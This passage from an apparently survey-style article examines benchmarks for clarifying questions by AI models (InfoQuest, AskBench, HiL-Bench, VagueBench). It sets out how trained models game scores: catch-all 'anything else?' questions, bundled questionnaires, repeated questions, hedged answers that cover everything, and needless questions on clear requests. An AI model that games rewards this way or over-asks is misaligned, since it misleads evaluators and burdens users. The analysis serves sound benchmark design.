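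The trained assistant's advantage was much smaller with people, however. Its lead in similarity was between 0.014 and 0.034, compared with 0.040 to 0.195 with simulated users, depending on the measure and the conditions. One likely reason is that people left less out. Their first requests had a median length of 74 words, and they could look at the photograph while writing. They also answered a median of only three questions per round, while the patient simulated user answered between eight and nine on average.

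| | Untrained assistant | Trained assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered per round | 4.90 | 2.81 |
| Words in the questions and answers | 195 | 267 |
| Time per round | 534 seconds | 440 seconds |

When the assistants could decide whether to keep asking a simulated user, the trained one asked more questions than the untrained one, which rarely asked. With people, the trained one asked fewer, because both assistants kept asking until the participant stopped, and participants stopped earlier with the trained one. Pranav M R and colleagues suggest that people stop once they feel they have communicated enough. Their impatient simulated user couldn't show this effect because it stopped at a random point, regardless of what it had already revealed. An assistant trained with that user recovered 65.9% of the details from impatient users, less than the 69.1% recovered by the one trained with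 a patient user.

The ranking therefore held, but this was an easy case. The study compared two versions of one small model, and the trained version scored nearly three times as high as the other in simulation. This result doesn't show whether a simulated user can correctly rank two assistants that are only a few points apart, as many of the models in InfoQuest and RegretBench are.

### People who don't yet know what they want

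Even the participants in the image study had a fixed target they could look at whenever they liked, which many users lack. Pranav M R and colleagues acknowledge that people often delegate tasks before deciding what they want, accept a range of results, or prefer to leave some decisions to the assistant.

A good question can change what the user wants. The lonely student might ask for help finding parties and realise, when the assistant asks what they enjoyed at home, that they would rather join a choir. InfoQuest would probably give this question no credit, because the student's goal and constraints are fixed before the conversation starts. A benchmark with fixed hidden items treats every question as an attempt to retrieve a fact, so it can't give credit for helping someone decide what they want.

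The argument for fixed targets is that they make results repeatable. Zhang and colleagues fix VagueBench's hidden preferences for this reason, though they know shoppers' preferences can emerge or change during a conversation. If the simulated student could change their mind freely, one assistant might face a student who wants a choir while another faces one who still wants parties. A difference between the assistants' scores could then come from the student rather than the questions.

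A benchmark may be able to include changes of mind and still treat every assistant the same way, because the changes can be scripted. For example, the simulated student could always lose interest in parties once the assistant mentions the cost or asks about hobbies. The benchmark could then test whether the assistant notices the change and drops its earlier plan. The script would still cover only the changes its author thought of.

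### Checks on each benchmark

The table lists the main checks for the four benchmarks whose hidden items come from people or language models. MT-InfoSeek and RegretBench rely on formal problems and fixed lists of readings, so they need different checks.

| Benchmark | Good results | Poor or mixed results | Not yet done |
|---|---|---|---|
| InfoQuest | – | – | Comparing the judge with people; testing whether an assistant can learn the constraints only by asking |
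| AskBench | Judges agree on final answers (96% to 98%); few items have severe faults (2% to 4%) | Judges often disagree about checklists (60% to 80% agreement); most of Gemini's correct answers came without full coverage | Comparing the judge with people; testing with real users |
| HiL-Bench | The judge matches human labels (97% precision, 91% recall); models almost always fail without asking; resolving more gaps goes with solving more database tasks | Ask-F1 is a poor guide to success on software tasks | Testing with people answering the questions |
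| VagueBench | Labels and readings of replies match those of people (kappa 0.79 to 0.83) | People agreed that vague requests need a question, but they had seen the complete versions | Testing with real users |

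## How scores can be raised without better questions

When developers train a model on a score, the model learns to repeat whatever earned points. If it can earn points without asking better questions, it will probably learn to do that instead, which researchers call reward hacking. Training is a hard test of a benchmark because it exposes weaknesses that ordinary models never exploit.

### "Is there anything else?"

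The clearest case comes from Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*. They trained a small model to ask questions on behalf of an agent that handles shop orders and flight bookings. After each of the agent's actions, the small model reads the conversation and may put one question to a simulated user. Its reward depends on how much the reply helps it predict the user's full goal:

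reward = average log-probability of the goal's tokens after the reply − the same average before it.

In one example, a customer wants to exchange a pair of sneakers for grey leather ones in size 10 and use a particular gift card. Asking how she wants to pay gets the card number and raises the average from −3.26 to −2.62, for a reward of about 0.65. Asking her to confirm that she wants the grey sneakers lowers the average slightly, for a reward of about −0.05, while asking nothing gives a reward of zero.

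In early runs, the model soon settled on repeatedly asking whether the user had any additional information to provide. The simulated user was instructed to cooperate and reveal its goal gradually, so it responded to each vague question by revealing the next part. The reward was accurate in a sense, since the model did learn something each time. But the simulated user chose what to reveal, so the model no longer had to work out what mattered.

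Deng and colleagues replaced the cooperative user with a stricter one during training. This user answers catch-all questions with "No, that's all" or "Just do what I asked", and may ask for a more specific question. They also had it reply "Who are you talking to?" when a model copies the placeholder text from its instructions instead of writing a question, presumably because that had happened.

The test used the cooperative user again, with 115 new retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. The training had covered only retail.

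| Who asks the questions | Retail tasks solved | Airline tasks solved | Clarifying turns per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 16.5% | 14.3% | 0 |
| Small model, untrained | 16.5% | 13.3% | 4.2 |
| Small model, rewarded by a judge of question quality | 18.3% | 8.0% | 2.9 |
| Small model, rewarded for information | 18.3% | 17.3% | 1.3 |

The drop from 4.2 clarifying turns to 1.3 suggests that the model no longer asked questions just to get hints. As the third row shows, a judge that rates how good a question looks can train a model to write good-looking questions. On the airline tasks, asking these questions gave worse results than asking none. The gains in the last row are small, since three percentage points on 50 airline tasks is one or two tasks per run. There was also little room for improvement, because the agent solved only 20% of the retail tasks and 16% of the airline tasks when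 the user stated the whole goal at the start.

The strict user's "No, that's all" is untrue when the user still has a gift card to mention, and a real customer might well mention it if asked. "Anything else?" is a sensible last question after several specific ones, so a fairer simulated user might answer it once and then refuse to answer it again. VagueBench and AskBench already withhold hidden items from catch-all questions, but InfoQuest's hints can still raise the score of an assistant that asks no specific questions.

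*InfoPO* (Kong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) addresses the same risk by changing the reward instead of the user. It rewards a turn if the reply changes what the model does next, compared with what it would have done had the reply been "No information found." The model attempts each task five times. If all five get the same result, task success can't distinguish them, so the information reward has its greatest weight. The more the results differ, the more training relies on task success.

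Among the tenth of turns with the highest information rewards, 58.8% were targeted questions and 12.4% were generic open ones. When Kong and colleagues removed the variable weighting, generic questions became much more frequent and conversations grew longer. Rewarding information alone apparently doesn't help a model finish the task. A small Qwen3 model trained that way averaged 0.319 across their benchmarks, slightly below the 0.326 it scored with no training and well below the 0.481 it averaged with the full method.

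### Five items in one question

Suppose an assistant asks for a laptop buyer's budget, deadline, purpose, preferred weight and screen size in a single message. VagueBench's simulated user releases all five items, so the assistant recovers 5 items per turn. If it asked the same things one at a time, it would recover 1 per turn. In HiL-Bench the single message resolves at most one gap, which gives a precision of 100%, a recall of 20% and an Ask-F1 of

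2 × 1 × 0.2 / (1 + 0.2) = 33%,

while five separate questions would score 100%. The two benchmarks rank the same two assistants in opposite orders, and neither order reflects better questions, because the questions are the same.

Zhang and colleagues' training method, DialogGRPO, gives a model some incentive to pack several items into one question, because it rewards a question for each hidden item it recovers. They cap this reward so that one very productive question can't dominate. When they removed the reward, the trained model recovered 0.68 items per turn instead of 0.76 on intent-vague requests, which they attribute to the weaker incentive. Even with the reward, the model recovered less than one item per turn on average, so it can't have been sending long questionnaires very often, though a future model trained harder to recover more items per turn might.

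AskBench's training reward does less to discourage questionnaires. A message that covers every hidden item earns the full point, and the formula doesn't deduct anything for parts that match no hidden item. A doctor's standard twenty-question intake form would therefore score as well as four well-chosen questions about a patient with chest pain, even if the assistant sent the same form to everyone. Counting each part of a message as a separate question would close this gap and the one in VagueBench.

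### The same question again

Ask-F1 is supposed to stop an agent from raising its score by asking many questions. It works against irrelevant ones, as the earlier example of fifty questions with an Ask-F1 of 14.5% shows. But the published formula counts a question as relevant if it targets any gap in the task, including one that the agent has already resolved. An agent could resolve four of five gaps with its first four questions and then repeat one of them 46 times. All fifty questions would be relevant, so its precision would be 100%, its recall 80% and its Ask-F1

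2 × 1 × 0.8 / (1 + 0.8) = 89%.

A person would find these fifty questions at least as annoying as the original fifty.

The reward that Trinh and colleagues use for training deducts points for repeated questions. The Ask-F1 formula doesn't, although the scoring code may. The published averages allow a rough check. Multiplying the number of questions per task by the precision gives the number of relevant questions per task. If models repeated questions and the repeats counted as relevant, this number would be higher than the number of gaps resolved. The table shows the database tasks.

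| Model | Questions per task | Relevant questions per task | Gaps resolved per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.6 | 2.35 | 2.36 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.5 | 2.44 | 2.44 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.7 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 1.0 | 0.55 | 0.56 |

The last two columns agree to within rounding, and so do the figures for the software tasks. Either the scorer ignores repeats or the models rarely repeated a successful question. Either way, repetition hasn't inflated the published scores. The formula should still count only the first question that resolves each gap, because training a model directly on Ask-F1 would otherwise reward it for repeating successful questions.

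The formula for AskBench's training reward has the same weakness, since it gives credit for every hidden item the latest message asks about, even if the user has already supplied it. VagueBench and InfoQuest count each item only once, so repeating a question uses a turn without raising the score.

### Answers that cover everything

An assistant can also raise its score by writing one answer that suits several possible users, rather than relying on questions. This can work on InfoQuest because many of its checklist items call for suggestions. A long message could recommend free events on campus, language exchanges, fifteen-minute activities, new platforms and ways to stay authentic, then ask about the user's timetable and audience. It would touch on most of the checklist for both the lonely student and the influencer. Pairing two users with each request doesn't prevent this, because one message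 can address both.

The main protection is the judge's instruction to reject generic replies. A word limit or a length penalty, as in RegretBench, would also help.

VagueBench's coverage F1 deducts for unsupported assumptions, which makes this approach less profitable but doesn't rule it out. Suppose an assistant answers "Recommend a laptop" with a buying guide that offers two options for each of the five hidden details, one of them right each time. With the aim, it gets six things right out of eleven, and it covers all six things the user wanted. Its coverage F1 is

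2 × 6 / (11 + 6) = 71%,

compared with 36% for the assistant in the earlier example that recommended one laptop without asking. Zhang and colleagues' best trained model averages 67% on their vaguest requests. The buying guide leaves the user to do the choosing, which is what they wanted help with. A benchmark could prevent this by requiring one definite recommendation, much as AskBench requires a single final answer.

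### Asking only when it is easy

An assistant can also get a high figure for items recovered per turn by asking only when the gap is obvious, since conversations without a question don't count. Gemini 3.1 Pro's 0.80, mentioned earlier, came from nine conversations. A simple correction is to score conversations without a question as zero, which is the same as multiplying the figure by the ask rate.

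| Model, on fully vague requests | Ask rate | Items per turn where it asked | Items per turn, counting silence as zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.6% | 0.80 | 0.03 |
| GPT-5.4 | 10.8% | 0.65 | 0.07 |
| Qwen3.5-27B with a prompt to ask | 47.2% | 0.38 | 0.18 |
| Qwen3.5-27B after DialogGRPO | 91.2% | 0.87 | 0.79 |

The correction moves Gemini from second place to last. But with this correction alone, an assistant could raise its score by asking about everything, so a benchmark also needs complete requests, which the assistant should answer without asking anything.

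### Training on AskBench's checklist

Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B on math and medical questions with missing details. They rewarded or penalized the model for its clarifying questions, as described earlier, and for its final answer. They also trained a version to imitate finished conversations in which the assistant asks questions before answering. HealthBench, in the last row, is a separate test of health advice.

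| Result | Original model | Trained by imitation | Trained with rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every missing detail resolved (coverage) | 21.4% | 57.9% | 67.9% |
| Correct answers to requests with missing details | 33.2% | 42.5% | 61.5% |
| Conversations with a needless question | 0.3% | 11.1% | 3.0% |
| HealthBench score | 0.526 | 0.247 | 0.606 |

Training by imitation raised coverage by 36 percentage points but accuracy by only nine, and it made the model's health advice much worse. Anyone looking only at coverage would have considered it a success. Training with rewards improved all three, but slightly increased the rate of needless questions.

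However, the trained model seems to have become less willing to answer clear requests. Zhao and colleagues also tested it on IN3, a set of tasks labelled vague or clear. It asked for clarification on about 94% of the vague tasks, up from 65%, but it answered only 62.5% of the clear ones directly, down from 100%. These rates all fit a sample of 17 vague tasks and eight clear ones, in which case the model would have answered five clear tasks directly instead of eight. A difference of three tasks is weak evidence, but the version trained to correct false claims also answered fewer clear tasks directly, only half of them.

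The reward is a plausible reason for this. Every training conversation starts from a request with missing or false information, so the model never practises on a request that needs no question. The formula also deducts two points for an answer on any turn before the last, even if the assistant already knows everything it needs, but only 0.8 points for an irrelevant question. If the training followed the formula literally, a model that had learned everything early would score higher by asking an irrelevant question than by answering. The model rarely did this on requests with missing details, but the version trained to correct false claims asked a needless question in 46% of conversations with false claims, compared with 0.8% before training.

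AskBench uses Qwen3-30B-A3B as both the simulated user and the judge, and the same model was also used for both in training. The trained model could therefore have learned what this judge accepts as well as how to ask. But the ranking stayed the same under another judge, so the main gain is probably real.

Their scores on ordinary exam questions are harder to believe. The version trained to correct false claims scored 78.1% on GPQA-d, a set of graduate-level science questions, and 99.2% on the medical questions in MedQA. The original model scored 30.9% and 65.3%, and GPT-4.1 scored 70.1% and 91.8%. Practice at correcting false claims in mathematics and medicine shouldn't teach a 7-billion-parameter model that much science. The same judge scored these answers, and the published checks with other judges don't cover them. GPQA-d is multiple choice, so a program could score it by comparing the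 chosen letter with the right one.

### Training on HiL-Bench's questions

Trinh and colleagues trained their Qwen3 model on 120 tasks from each domain, in separate runs. The reward covered only the model's questions, but the trained model also solved more new tasks. The model behind ask_human() classifies questions as relevant in both training and the test, so an agent could learn wordings that this particular model accepts, which would raise Ask-F1 without better questions. Task success is checked separately, by whether a database query returns the right rows or a software change passes its tests, so solving more tasks requires the agent to use what it learns from its questions.

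The skill also carried over to the other kind of task, at about half the strength.

| Ask-F1 on new tasks | Untrained | Trained on the other domain | Trained on the same domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Database | 18% | 30% | 46% |
| Software | 4% | 12% | 21% |

Trinh and colleagues conclude that the model learned to detect uncertainty in general, not a rule for each domain. The transfer is good evidence that it learned more than which database terms tend to be undefined. But it could have learned something simpler than detecting uncertainty, such as that every task in this benchmark has three to five gaps. An agent that knows this should keep asking until it has found at least three, whatever the task. All 300 tasks have gaps, so results on them can't distinguish the two explanations. Adding some of the original, complete tasks would distinguish them, because an agent that had learned only to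 expect gaps would ask about those too.

### Training on VagueBench's hidden items

DialogGRPO prepares all its conversations in advance. For each training request, GLM-5.1, a large Chinese model, is given the hidden items and proposes several questions that an assistant might ask. It also plays the user and answers each one. The software builds a map of possible conversations by repeating this after every reply that reveals something new and merging conversations that have uncovered the same items by different routes.

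Each question on the map then gets a two-part score. The first part is the capped reward for items the question recovers immediately. The second estimates the question's later effect by sampling continuations of the conversation and averaging their final coverage F1, minus a deduction for each turn. The software compares each question with the alternatives at the same point in the conversation, and Qwen3.5-27B learns to imitate the better ones more strongly. Qwen is never given the hidden items. Zhang and colleagues also tried plain imitation of the best conversations.

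| | Original Qwen3.5-27B | Imitation | DialogGRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask rate, complete requests | 1.6% | 6.4% | 5.2% |
| Ask rate, intent-vague requests | 1.6% | 82.0% | 88.4% |
| Ask rate, fully vague requests | 2.0% | 85.6% | 91.2% |
| Coverage F1, complete requests | 58% | 71% | 74% |
| Coverage F1, intent-vague requests | 49% | 60% | 64% |
| Coverage F1, fully vague requests | 38% | 63% | 67% |

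The model asks about nearly all the vague requests and few of the complete ones. A benchmark designer would hope for these rates, and a prompt alone couldn't achieve them.

Zhang and colleagues attribute this restraint to the comparison between questions, which they say discourages asking when no candidate would reveal much. This is hard to reconcile with their formula, which scores each question relative to the others at the same point. If all are equally useless, all get the same weight and the model learns to imitate every one. The restraint more likely comes from training conversations that end in an answer, since plain imitation produced nearly the same restraint.

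Training raised coverage F1 by 16 percentage points even on complete requests, which serve as a control because nothing is hidden and the model seldom asks. That gain must come from answers that follow the stated request more closely. On intent-vague requests the gain was 15 points, so better answers could account for all of it. Training clearly added something beyond better answers only on fully vague requests, where the gain was 29 points, and the questions are the likely reason.

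The complete requests are in the words of real users, but a language model rewrote all the vague ones, so a model trained on thousands of such pairs might learn to ask whenever it recognises the rewriting style. Results on AmbigQA, whose questions Zhang and colleagues didn't rewrite, make this a serious possibility. The trained Qwen asked for clarification on only 16.3% of the ambiguous questions there, well above the original model's 1.1% but far below the 90% or so in VagueBench. The published scores also imply that roughly a third of its clarifying questions were about unambiguous requests. Some drop is to be expected, because ambiguity differs from missing detail. A direct test would be to have the language model also paraphrase the complete requests, without removing anything, and check whether the ask rate stays near 5%.

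### New tasks and new users

Testing on tasks a model hasn't trained on prevents it from scoring well by memorising answers. HiL-Bench keeps 100 of its 300 tasks private for this reason. VagueBench reserves 250 complete requests and their vaguer versions for testing. However, its developers publish the data, so a later model may have trained on them.

A model that has learned to ask "Is there anything else?" will do just as well on a new task if the same cooperative user answers it, so testers have to change the user to detect this habit. Deng and colleagues trained with a strict user and tested with a cooperative one. Training with a cooperative user and testing with a strict one is a harder test for an assistant that may have learned to rely on the user's cooperation.

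Kong and colleagues trained an agent with GPT-4o-mini as the user, then tested it with three users. The table shows the agent's average scores on three sets of tasks. The second user is GPT-4o-mini with stricter instructions to follow the rules and use its tools correctly.

| Simulated user in the test | UserGym | ColBench | τ²-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, as in training | 0.552 | 0.480 | 0.173 |
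| GPT-4o-mini with stricter instructions | 0.563 | 0.483 | 0.203 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.558 | 0.502 | 0.215 |

The agent did at least as well with the unfamiliar users, so it can't have depended much on quirks of the original one. But the stronger users make fewer mistakes, which matters most in τ²-Bench, where the user also has to operate tools. Kong and colleagues don't report how the untrained model did with the unfamiliar users, so the table doesn't show how much of the improvement from training remains when the user changes.

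Switching to real people is the most demanding change of user, and the assistant that Pranav M R and colleagues trained kept a lead with them, though a smaller one. Their training reward had an obvious weakness: it counted the hidden details that appeared in the final image description and deducted nothing for invented ones. An assistant could have earned points by filling its description with guesses, but the test without questions, described earlier, rules this out.
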